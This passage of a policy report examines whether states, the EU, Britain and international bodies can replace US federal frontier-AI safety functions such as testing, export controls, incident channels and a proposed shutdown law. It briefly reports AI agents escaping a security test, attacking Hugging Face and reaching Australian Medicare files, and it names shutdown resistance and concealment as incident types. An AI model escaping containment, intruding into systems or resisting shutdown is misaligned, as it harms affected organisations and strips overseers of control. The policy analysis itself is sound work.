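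The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will set the agenda and host the meetings. But the G7 works by agreement and the OECD runs the reporting site, so the administration could not easily abolish the scheme alone. It is more likely to neglect it. The jump in French participation in 2026 suggests that a host government can recruit companies when it tries, and an uninterested one could let participation fall.

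The presidency could also improve the scheme. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies state which parts of their reports an independent auditor has checked, and what the auditor found. Six companies have promised under the White House Accord to hire outside auditors. The administration could ask all six to publish a summary through the OECD, which would bring in Meta and xAI, the two developers that have never filed. It has given no sign of planning this.

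### Other voluntary channels

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks that set limits on acceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. This commits them to much more than answering a questionnaire would, but no one has the job of checking whether they comply. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks that followed, and most were weak by their criteria. Anthropic's scored highest and that of the Canadian company Cohere lowest. The commitments probably did more for safety as a model for legislation such as SB 53 than they did directly.

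Governments also cooperate through their testing bodies. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, with the United States as its first chair. In December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name dropped the word "safety" but the testing work continued, as happened when the American institute became CAISI. Members compare methods and run joint tests. The network cannot require anything of developers, and access to unreleased models depends on what each member, such as the British institute, can arrange.

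The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, reviews the published evidence on what advanced AI can do and what risks it creates. It is written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The United States reportedly declined to endorse the second, which came out anyway. A government without its own experts can learn from the report that a danger exists, but the group can't require a company to share unpublished test results.

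### Proposals for a stronger body

The escapes by AI agents in the summer of 2026 revived interest in rules firmer than voluntary reporting. Before then, at the G7's June summit, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had called for countries to share information and for independent bodies to evaluate models before release, much as aircraft are tested before they fly. On 22 September, 20 countries issued a joint statement at the UN General Assembly calling for stronger oversight, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Finland and Norway appear to have led the effort. A week later, Virkkunen told a Brussels conference that the EU would keep seeking an international agreement on AI safety despite American opposition.

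The EU tried again after the midterm elections, hoping that Trump's weaker position would help. According to a Financial Times report summarized by Uuk, von der Leyen saw an opening to discuss global rules with Congress, though she expected it to take time, and Virkkunen was raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the UN. A Democratic Congress could pass a domestic law that matched European rules, but it could not negotiate a pact because the president conducts the country's diplomacy. For the next two years, the EU would still need Trump's agreement or a pact without the United States.

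Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney proposed a Technology Stability Board in a Bloomberg interview in mid-September, CityNews reported in *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). It would be modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 to monitor the world's financial system. That board's recommendations are not legally binding either, but they matter because its members include the central banks and regulators that can apply them at home.

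The Canadian version would have a more demanding job than the Financial Stability Board, which does not examine individual banks. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the Canadian body would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites, but those inspectors rely on agreements that governments have accepted as binding.

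Any body that tests frontier models needs access to them, and most of the leading developers are American. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its most advanced models. Anthropic concluded that it would have to verify every user's nationality, and switched the models off for all customers instead. A board of willing countries therefore could not count on access to a model that the US government wanted to withhold from other countries. It could still pool test methods and incident reports, and its members could use their own laws to get information from companies that sell in their markets.

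On 3 December Solomon said the board had become more urgent and that countries needed to set something up "very quickly", according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). When reporters asked whether it was certain to happen, he said only that Canada was working with its allies.

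## Safety functions that only a national government can perform

Canada could hire experts for a testing board and pay for its computers, but it could not make an American company hand over a model. Other safety functions of the US government are just as hard to move. Whether another venue can take over a function, its substitutability, depends on four tests:

- legal authority: do the venue's present laws let it do the job?
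- access to information: can it get the facts it needs, including secret ones?
- technical capacity: does it have the people and equipment?
- reach over the developer: can it make an American company comply?

The table lists which tests each venue fails for each of six functions. A legislature could fix some failures of authority by passing a new law, but it cannot give itself access to another country's secrets that way.

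| Function | A US state fails on | The EU fails on | The UK fails on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models against classified knowledge of weapons | Information, capacity | Information, capacity | Authority, reach |
| Sharing threat intelligence and protecting weights from foreign states | Information, capacity | Information, and partly capacity | Reach |
| Export controls on chips | Authority, information, capacity | Reach, except over chipmaking machines | Reach |
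| Compelled reporting across the whole United States | Reach, in part | Reach over models kept out of Europe | Authority, reach |
| An order to stop a dangerous system | Authority in part, information | Reach outside Europe | Authority, reach outside Britain |
| Talks with rival governments about incidents | Authority in part, information | Information, reach | Information, reach |

### Testing against secret knowledge

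To judge whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which steps the public literature leaves out. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes those steps secret in the United States. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the arsenal, guards this information, and California cannot give its own officials clearance to read it.

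This work continued after the 2025 reversal. That August, Anthropic and the NNSA announced a filter that separates dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about topics such as power stations. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that it could safely share, and Anthropic used the list to build the filter. A state could require companies to use such a filter, but would have to trust the NNSA that the list was accurate.

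CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has agreements with developers that cover unclassified evaluations of risks in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to National Law Review. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that under the May 2026 agreements, the centre can test models before release, assess them afterwards and do related research. CyberScoop reported that developers had already given CAISI and its British counterpart access to models, training data and classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests).

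At the end of June, Anthropic also promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to give the government earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It would lend staff and computing power to the testers and quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards.

All of this is voluntary. CAISI also has no statute, though the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have given it one. Axios reported that Chris Fall became CAISI's director after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out four days into the job. An outside body could replace much of CAISI's unclassified testing if developers cooperated. Classified testing is much harder to replace, and the public knows less about how much of it takes place.

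### Warnings about foreign spies

A developer can secure its model weights, but it may not know that a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal them. The National Security Agency collects intelligence on such attempts, the FBI investigates them, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, passes technical warnings to companies. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share what they know with the government.

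This function weakened in 2025 without anyone deciding to abolish it. Congress let the 2015 act lapse at the end of September and revived it in November with a short extension. CISA also lost about a third of its staff that year.

In June 2026, Trump's order on advanced AI created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute fixes, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*. Anthropic agreed to take part and to show officials its reports on misuse before publishing them. The order also calls for agencies to help state and local authorities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. States can penalise a company that neglects the security practices in its own framework, but they have no foreign intelligence agencies to find out who is about to attack it.

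Britain has its own intelligence agencies and shares a great deal of intelligence with the United States. It can warn a developer in San Francisco but can't make the developer act. In the European Union, the intelligence agencies belong to the member states, so the AI Office depends on what they choose to share.

### Chips

Training frontier AI models takes large numbers of advanced chips, so a government that controls their sale can slow a rival's progress. The US Bureau of Industry and Security controls chip exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its rules can also cover chips made in Taiwan if the manufacturer used American technology.

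In May 2025 the bureau rescinded Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which had capped chip exports country by country (*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Harvard Law Review). The rule had also put model weights on the control list (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). In December the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report, but none had shipped. Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments.

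The Commerce Department tightened policy again in November. It issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, and a week later it blacklisted seven companies in Southeast Asia.

Nvidia has its headquarters in California, but a state law against selling its chips to China would almost certainly fail in court. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business in Burma, because it interfered with the authority over sanctions that Congress had given the president. Europe has more power over chip exports than the states do. The Dutch government controls exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, without which China struggles to make its own advanced chips. But the Dutch government has no authority over Nvidia's sales, so it could not have replaced the limits that Washington relaxed.

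### Reports from the whole country

Compelled reporting is the easiest of these functions to replace. The Bureau of Industry and Security collected reports from AI developers under the Defense Production Act until Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Nearly every large developer does business in California, so a state reporting requirement can cover most of the US industry. A company that trained its models in Texas and sold them only to the Pentagon might escape the requirement, but there is no obvious example.

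California's legislature chose not to require developers to report planned training runs. The state could add that requirement unless Congress preempts the subject. The EU already requires developers to notify it when a model will cross its computing threshold.

A state has more trouble than a federal department checking companies' answers. California is still arguing with OpenAI over its subpoenas, and the AI Office went back to developers in November with further questions. A federal department can compare a company's report with intelligence or with records of chip sales. But it still has to request the report, and the federal government stopped making these requests in 2025. The Defense Production Act would let a later president resume them, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act.

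### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

In June 2026 a federal department used an export law to stop a frontier model. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found how to bypass some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

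On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring foreign users from Fable 5 and one other model, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and it led the company to switch both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

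The two sides disagreed about the danger. Rozenshtein writes that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had exposed a few minor software flaws that weaker models could also find. It also said that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. That makes the emergency look doubtful, though CAISI's view is known here only from Anthropic's description.

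Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Rozenshtein says this was the first time the government had used export controls to limit access to an AI model. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor exports to China.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. A person who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the weights or source code, and the Harvard Law Review essay points out that Commerce itself said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The letter also cited a rule on military intelligence in a short list of countries, yet it covered foreigners from every country. Commerce could reply that rivals copy models through distillation, which means asking a model huge numbers of questions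 and training their own system on the answers. Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the larger legal question seems to remain open.

The order was also a strange way to deal with a dangerous model, because Americans could have kept using Fable, however dangerous it was, if Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality. Export law let Commerce act within hours, faster than a California court or the AI Office could easily have acted, but it gave the department no power to protect Americans from a domestically made model.

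Since then the government has exercised similar control mostly by asking. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that officials wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a small group of partners the government had approved. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relayed a July CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for their lists of partners with access to models for cybersecurity. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

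Participation may be voluntary in law, but a company that has seen the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's model has good reason to take part. The public can't read the terms because only participating companies see the government's framework, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

### The bill to create a kill switch

On 23 July, six weeks after the Fable letter, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to create an explicit power to shut down an AI model. They were responding to the escape of OpenAI's agents. Lieu said the federal government needed "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

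The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users or shut the system down. It would also have to report incidents within 15 days.

After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. A company that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and if the secretary didn't respond within five days, the request would count as refused.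 After that, the company could go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

Under the bill, an incident could be at least 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, a system that resists being shut down or hides what it is doing, or a broader loss of control. But the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began in a security test, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have covered the case that prompted it. The government's best answer is that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The bill also does not cover models that a company never offers to outsiders.

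Lieu's bill gives the intelligence director a role, which suggests that its sponsors think a shutdown decision may need secret information. But the bill wouldn't stop a state from passing its own shutdown law, and Newsom has asked California officials to consider one. Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in California, so a state order would be easy to deliver. However, California has no shutdown statute and no dependable way of knowing when to use one. The federal government has no such statute either, and Lieu's bill will lapse at the end of the current Congress unless it passes first.

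### A channel to Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". No statute created the channel or the talks, because the president conducts diplomacy under the Constitution, mainly through the State Department.

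Biden's officials held talks with China on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nothing comparable seems to have happened in 2025. The incident channel is new, so other venues had no earlier version to preserve.

The Constitution bars states from making treaties and requires Congress's consent for their agreements with foreign powers, but in practice states have some freedom. California links its carbon market with Quebec's, and in 2020 a federal court rejected the first Trump administration's attempt to end the link. California has also signed climate memorandums with the Chinese government, and could probably agree to exchange AI safety research in the same way.

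An incident channel needs a national government that can answer for its own military. Suppose an AI agent from an American laboratory breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Officials in Beijing will want to know whether the American military sent it. California's governor wouldn't know, and couldn't speak for the Pentagon even if he did. The British government and the EU can hold their own talks with China, but they couldn't vouch for an American system either.

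### Britain's access to American models

The UK's AI Security Institute is the strongest evidence that another national government can replace Washington in these functions. In April 2026 it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). It also helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. A government spokesperson quoted in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before public release as well.

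Testing frontier models doesn't require the American government. Britain has nuclear weapons, a defence laboratory for chemical and biological threats, and its own intelligence services, so it can bring secret knowledge to the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* includes a claim that the British institute has more overall capacity than CAISI.

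No law gives the institute access to developers' models, so it relies on memorandums of understanding with companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. These set out intentions but do not bind the companies. In 2026 Britain saw three ways it could lose this access.

A developer can decline to let the institute test a model before release. According to a Financial Times report relayed by IT Pro, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to the institute, although it let similar American organisations test it. This was the first time the institute had not tested an Anthropic model before release. Anthropic had not explained why by the time IT Pro published its article, and British officials worried about a wider turn to protectionism among US companies.

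The US government can also ask developers to delay giving models to foreign testers. Later that month the White House's cyber office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. If that is all it asked, Britain might lose only early access, but testers need early access to have a chance of influencing a release.

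Finally, Washington can forbid it. The June letter made no exception for allied governments. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the letter cut off cyber defenders in partner countries. Its terms would also have covered most of the institute's staff.

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said on X that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth", and he wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. A British law could compel a reluctant company that wanted British customers, but it could not override an American export order. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. A guarantee from the US government would be more useful than a memorandum with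 Anthropic, but it would depend on that government keeping its word, which limits its value as a hedge against a change in federal policy.

### The Medicare files in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it in September.

Australia's national government has its own intelligence agencies and a close alliance with the United States. Its laws apply to its own servers, and it could have investigated at once if it had known about the intrusion. Its data breach rules require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, but an organisation can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. Australia also dropped plans for mandatory "guardrails" in December 2025 and has no frontier AI law that would have required OpenAI to disclose the intrusion.

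Foreign rules would have helped Australia little. Even where California law, the EU's Code of Practice or the proposed FRONTIER Act would require a report, the company would send it to Californian, EU or US federal officials, who would then have to decide whether to tell the Australian government. The company could have told the Australian government directly in June, but no US or European law on frontier AI required it to.

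## Whether the venues fail together and whether hedging provokes preemption

Large frontier developers will soon have to submit safety reports in California, New York, Illinois and Brussels. How much security these rules provide depends less on their number than on whether a single event could remove them all. Congress can override state laws with one statute, so the risk of losing one state's law is not independent of the risk of losing the others.

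### An example with invented numbers

Suppose each of three state laws has a 30% chance of disappearing within five years, independently of the others. The chance that all three disappear is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

Suppose instead that Congress has a 25% chance of passing a ceiling that bars all three laws, and that if it doesn't, each state has a 10% chance of repealing its own. Any one law disappears 32.5% of the time, which is hardly worse than before. But all three disappear if Congress acts, so the chance of losing everything rises to about 25%. A fourth state law with the same risks would lower that figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

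A foreign rule helps much more, because Congress cannot preempt it. If the foreign government has a 40% chance of weakening its rule, whatever happens in Washington, the chance of losing everything is only about 10%.

| Invented case | Chance that no rule survives |
|---|---|
| Three state laws with independent risks | 2.7% |
| Three state laws and a possible federal ceiling | About 25% |
| The same, plus a foreign rule with a 40% chance of being weakened | About 10% |
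| The same, if trade pressure raises that 40% to 60% | About 15% |

The relevant figure is the foreign rule's risk of failing in years when the state laws are already gone. An administration determined enough to get a ceiling through Congress might also threaten Europe with Section 301 tariffs, so the last row may be more realistic. Even in that case, the foreign rule removes two fifths of the danger.

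The example treats a ceiling as removing all the protection, as the moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have done. A ceiling that came with federal duties would remove the protection only if a later administration neglected those duties.

Like Congress, the Supreme Court could weaken all three state acts at once. The acts share much of their text, so a ruling that California may not compel developers to publish their frameworks would probably end the same duty in New York and Illinois.

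A federal retreat can also make state action more likely. In "Partisan Federalism" (2014), the legal scholar Jessica Bulman-Pozen argued that states run by the party out of power in Washington become its base for opposing the president. All three frontier acts did follow the 2025 reversal, but this is only one episode, and Illinois's act also had Republican sponsors.

### One waiver and its many copies

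Car emissions show how one federal action can remove many state rules. California began regulating car pollution before the federal government did. By 1967 Congress feared what an appeals court later called an "anarchic patchwork", and barred every other state from setting its own standards for new cars. Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts this history in her September 2026 opinion in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*.

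California needs a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for its vehicle emission standards, but the agency may refuse one only on narrow grounds. Since 1977, other states have been allowed to adopt standards identical to California's. By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted some of them, and California's air regulator estimated that states following its rules accounted for about 40% of new car and light truck registrations.

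The EPA has refused a waiver in full only once. But in 2019, the first Trump administration withdrew the parts of a 2013 waiver that covered greenhouse gases and zero-emission cars. Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen then made their own agreements with California to keep reducing emissions, partly because they had already invested in cleaner cars. The Biden administration restored the waiver in 2022.

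The second Trump administration chose a method that is harder to undo. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a new agency rule without a Senate filibuster. The agency then cannot issue a similar rule unless Congress passes a law allowing it. In February 2025 the EPA relabelled three of California's waivers as "rules" and sent them to Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on such questions, and the Senate's parliamentarian concluded that waivers were not rules under the act. Congress cancelled all three anyway, and Trump signed the resolutions that June.

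Other states may copy California's standards only where California has a waiver, so their copies lost their legal basis too. The copying had extended the rule to many more drivers but had done almost nothing to protect it from a federal reversal.

California has had more success in court with the next group of waivers. The EPA relabelled four more in June 2026 and another two in July, and on 2 September Howell provisionally ordered it to withdraw or correct those changes, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack* (2026). *Calif. Asks DC Judge To Void EPA's 'Unlawful' Waiver Moves* (Chiem, 2026) reports that California has since asked for a final ruling that the relabelling was void. A separate case over the three cancelled waivers continues.

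The frontier AI acts are safer than California's car standards in one respect, because no state needs federal permission to enforce them. A federal AI law that barred state rules but let an agency grant exceptions would end that advantage, since the next administration could revoke the exceptions.

### What states achieved after the US left the Paris Agreement

The United States is the only country to have left the Paris Agreement on climate change, and it has done so twice, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes. The second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026.

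In 2017, after Trump first announced that the US would withdraw from the Paris Agreement, the governors of California, New York and Washington founded the U.S. Climate Alliance to keep working toward the agreement's goals. The coalition has since grown to two dozen governors, who represent about 55% of Americans, and its membership stayed stable after Trump returned to office, according to *Global climate governance remains resilient under Trump 2.0*. The U.S. Climate Alliance (2025) reports that its members cut their net greenhouse gas emissions by 24% between 2005 and 2023, compared with 16% in the other states.

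That comparison exaggerates what the coalition did. Twelve of the 18 years came before it existed, and the governors who joined tended to lead states that already favoured climate policy.

Bergquist and Warshaw (2023), in *How climate policy commitments influence energy systems and the economies*, isolated the effect of state policy more carefully. They combined 25 kinds of policy into an index for each state from 2000 to 2020, then tested whether emissions fell as a state's policies became stricter, allowing for fixed differences between states and for regional changes each year. An increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 5% lower carbon dioxide emissions per person from electricity and 2% lower emissions per person overall. The average state's index rose by 1.76 standard deviations over the period, which implies that overall emissions per person fell by about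 3.5%, compared with the Biden administration's promise to halve emissions by 2030.

Higher emissions elsewhere also offset some of the gains. Resources for the Future's *State Climate Policy Opportunities* modelled clean electricity standards across the coalition's states. In the model, emissions fell by 26 million tonnes a year in those states but rose by 6 million tonnes elsewhere, because investment in clean power moved to the states with the standards.

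Projections suggest that states can replace part of a federal policy but not most of it. With existing state policies and the federal rollbacks, researchers at the University of Maryland expect US emissions in 2035 to be 35% below their 2005 level, compared with a national target of 61 to 66%. The environmental group EDF projects a cut of 28%, or 39% if the leading states kept all their promises. In a more hopeful scenario, the University of Maryland (2025) finds that a cut of up to 56% is still feasible, but only if states and cities do much more and the federal government rejoins the effort after 2028.

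The United States was the only major economy whose emissions rose dramatically in 2025, according to a UN report described in *United Nations report highlights significant increase in U.S. climate pollution* (Hersher, 2026).

Frontier AI should be easier for states to address than climate change. A developer that sells one model nationwide has to follow California's rules for that model, even if 47 other states do nothing. A power station in Ohio does not have to follow California's rules, so each state that declines to act leaves its emissions untouched. However, nobody can measure how much risk a published safety framework removes in the way that climate researchers can measure tonnes of carbon dioxide.

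### Whether state laws provoke a federal ceiling

One objection to hedging is that it defeats itself, because companies that dislike state laws ask Congress for relief, and Congress responds by barring states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones. The 1967 ban on state car emissions standards is a precedent, since growing state activity was part of the reason for it.

Political scientists call a related habit venue shopping. *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1993) describes how groups that lose in one institution take their cause to a friendlier one. Safety advocates did this when they turned from Washington to the states, but companies can do it too. CCIA, the technology trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast. A group that keeps losing such contests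 has good reason to prefer Congress, where one victory would override all the states.

The objection rests on two claims, and the first is that state laws make a ceiling more likely. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act is some evidence for this, because it lists the three state frontier acts as the Act's targets. But Republicans proposed their ten-year moratorium before any of those three acts was law, so the acts cannot have provoked it. Other state laws and pending bills probably did.

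State laws can also make preemption harder, because they gain defenders. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a critic of heavy state regulation, told a panel that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Federal privacy bills failed partly because Californians in Congress refused to give up their state's existing privacy protections.

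The second claim is that if state laws provoke a federal ceiling, people will be worse off than if the states had done nothing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that passing the frontier acts raised the chance of a ceiling from 10% to 25%. The states would still have a 75% chance of keeping working laws, whereas inaction would have left them with none. The claim holds only if the ceiling removes more than the laws that provoked it, for example by also ending state rules on children's chatbots or by blocking better frontier laws later. A broad moratorium would do that, but a clause confined to frontier developers would do much less damage.

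The legal scholar Roderick Hills went further in "Against Preemption" (2007), arguing that state laws improve Congress's work because they make businesses want a federal law. An industry that faces no rules can block every bill. Once several states regulate it, the industry needs Congress to act, and its opponents can demand protections in return.

Events since 2025 fit this theory fairly well. The first two proposals for preemption offered no safety rules in exchange. By June 2026, California and New York had laws in place, and the House draft offered frameworks, incident reports and audits. The attack on Hugging Face cannot explain that offer because it happened a month later, but Anthropic's Mythos had already alarmed officials, which may have contributed. In November, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors proposed turning the act's ceiling into a floor, but the midterm results probably influenced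 that proposal more than the state laws did.

### The $600 billion estimate

The cost objection is that companies will have to follow 50 sets of rules. The best-known figure comes from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), which estimates how much preemption would benefit the federal budget through 2035. CFO Dive notes that CCIA lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google.

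The smaller part of the estimate is $39 billion in savings on government contracts. CCIA assumes that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive and that uniform rules would raise professional-services contractors' use of it by 20%. Together, these assumptions imply a 3% productivity gain. CCIA applies that gain to about $1.3 trillion of such contracts over the decade, extrapolated from one year's federal spending of about $126 billion.

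The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA takes a forecast from Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, and assumes the government collects 17.3% of the gain. In its table, CCIA attributes the entire gain to preemption, as though AI would add nothing to the economy if state laws remained.

CCIA's own assumption about contractors suggests a much lower number. If preemption increased AI use by 20% across the economy and the gains rose in proportion, it would account for a sixth of the tax revenue, or about $94 billion. CCIA gives no evidence for the 20% figure.

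The total also depends heavily on which forecasts CCIA chooses. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), by the same economist, put the benefit at up to $269 billion. Between the two versions, estimated contract savings fell from $65 billion to $39 billion, while estimated tax revenue rose from $204 billion to $561 billion.

Neither version measures what companies spend on compliance. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce describes an estimate based more closely on an actual law. It draws on a study that projected Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output under its 2024 AI act. But Colorado replaced the act before it took effect, and the act regulated discrimination rather than frontier safety.

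Counting laws exaggerates the patchwork too. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* cites an Institute for Family Studies survey that found states enacted 276 AI-related laws from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 of them regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. Most of the rest did things like fund research or set up task forces.

Some rules do conflict. Keith reported that Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do it. Schruers also said that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. Neither problem is serious for the frontier acts, which share most of their wording and put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The cost of complying with inconsistent rules is therefore a poor reason to remove the frontier acts, though it is a good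 reason to harmonise other AI laws.

### Whether a state or a foreign government should decide

*AI Companies Should Have a Single Rule Book to Follow*, an editorial carried by Bloomberg Government (2025), asked whether it was wise to put 50 statehouses in charge of regulating AI. The concern is stronger with a single state, because if developers apply California's rules everywhere, Texans live with the choices of a legislature they cannot vote out. The same problem arises with EU rules, since Americans cannot vote out the European Parliament.

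Trooper Sanders (2026), in *States are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI*, replies that the Constitution gives states broad powers over public health and safety. That justifies a state protecting its own residents, but it is a weaker answer for catastrophic risks, which cross state borders and affect national security. According to Keith, Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator who opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic risk to the federal government and subjects such as fraud and children's safety to the states. Yet he plans to reintroduce his bill on AI companies' safety plans because Congress has not acted.

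His position makes sense if the state law is only a hedge. Congress can displace the law whenever it agrees on something better, so the state is acting where Congress has not, rather than overruling a national decision. The objection would be much stronger if Congress had chosen to leave frontier AI unregulated, but the Senate voted overwhelmingly against stopping the states, and Congress never voted on ending the federal reports.

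Congress cannot preempt the EU's rules. The EU can fairly set conditions for products sold to Europeans, as the United States does for foreign cars and medicines. Its claim to regulate is weakest for a model that a company is only testing in California. Americans who want the EU to constrain American companies are relying on officials who answer to other voters and may trade the rules away for something those voters want more.

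### When a weak first law becomes the limit

A hedge can also do harm if it goes unrevised for too long. Legislators who have passed one law may consider the problem solved, and companies that have built their procedures around it will resist changes.

The states provide some evidence of this. New York's lawmakers gave up a stricter rule on stolen weights when they adopted California's language, including its condition that someone must be hurt. Illinois adopted the same condition. Both states thus adopted a California compromise that their own lawmakers had not negotiated.

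Federal bills have been less constrained by the early laws. The FRONTIER Act uses the same basic parts as the state acts, but it drops the injury condition and adds emergency powers. Car regulation developed similarly. The first federal emission standards largely copied California's, and California required onboard diagnostics two years before Congress did.

Preemption could still prevent a state from strengthening a weak law. On one reading of the FRONTIER Act's ban on "new" state obligations, California could keep SB 53 but not make it stricter. A state that expected such a clause would have reason to pass the strongest law it could before the federal one took effect.

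A law's durability also depends on who would lose if it disappeared. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) found that reforms tend to survive when companies invest in adapting to them and new groups come to depend on them. The carmakers that kept California's standards in 2019 had already spent money on cleaner cars. Publishing a safety framework takes far less investment, so a developer would lose little by abandoning it. Illinois's audits may last longer than the disclosure rules because they will create a profession whose income depends on them. Auditors would lobby to keep the requirement, though they might also defend a weak form of audit that is easy to sell.
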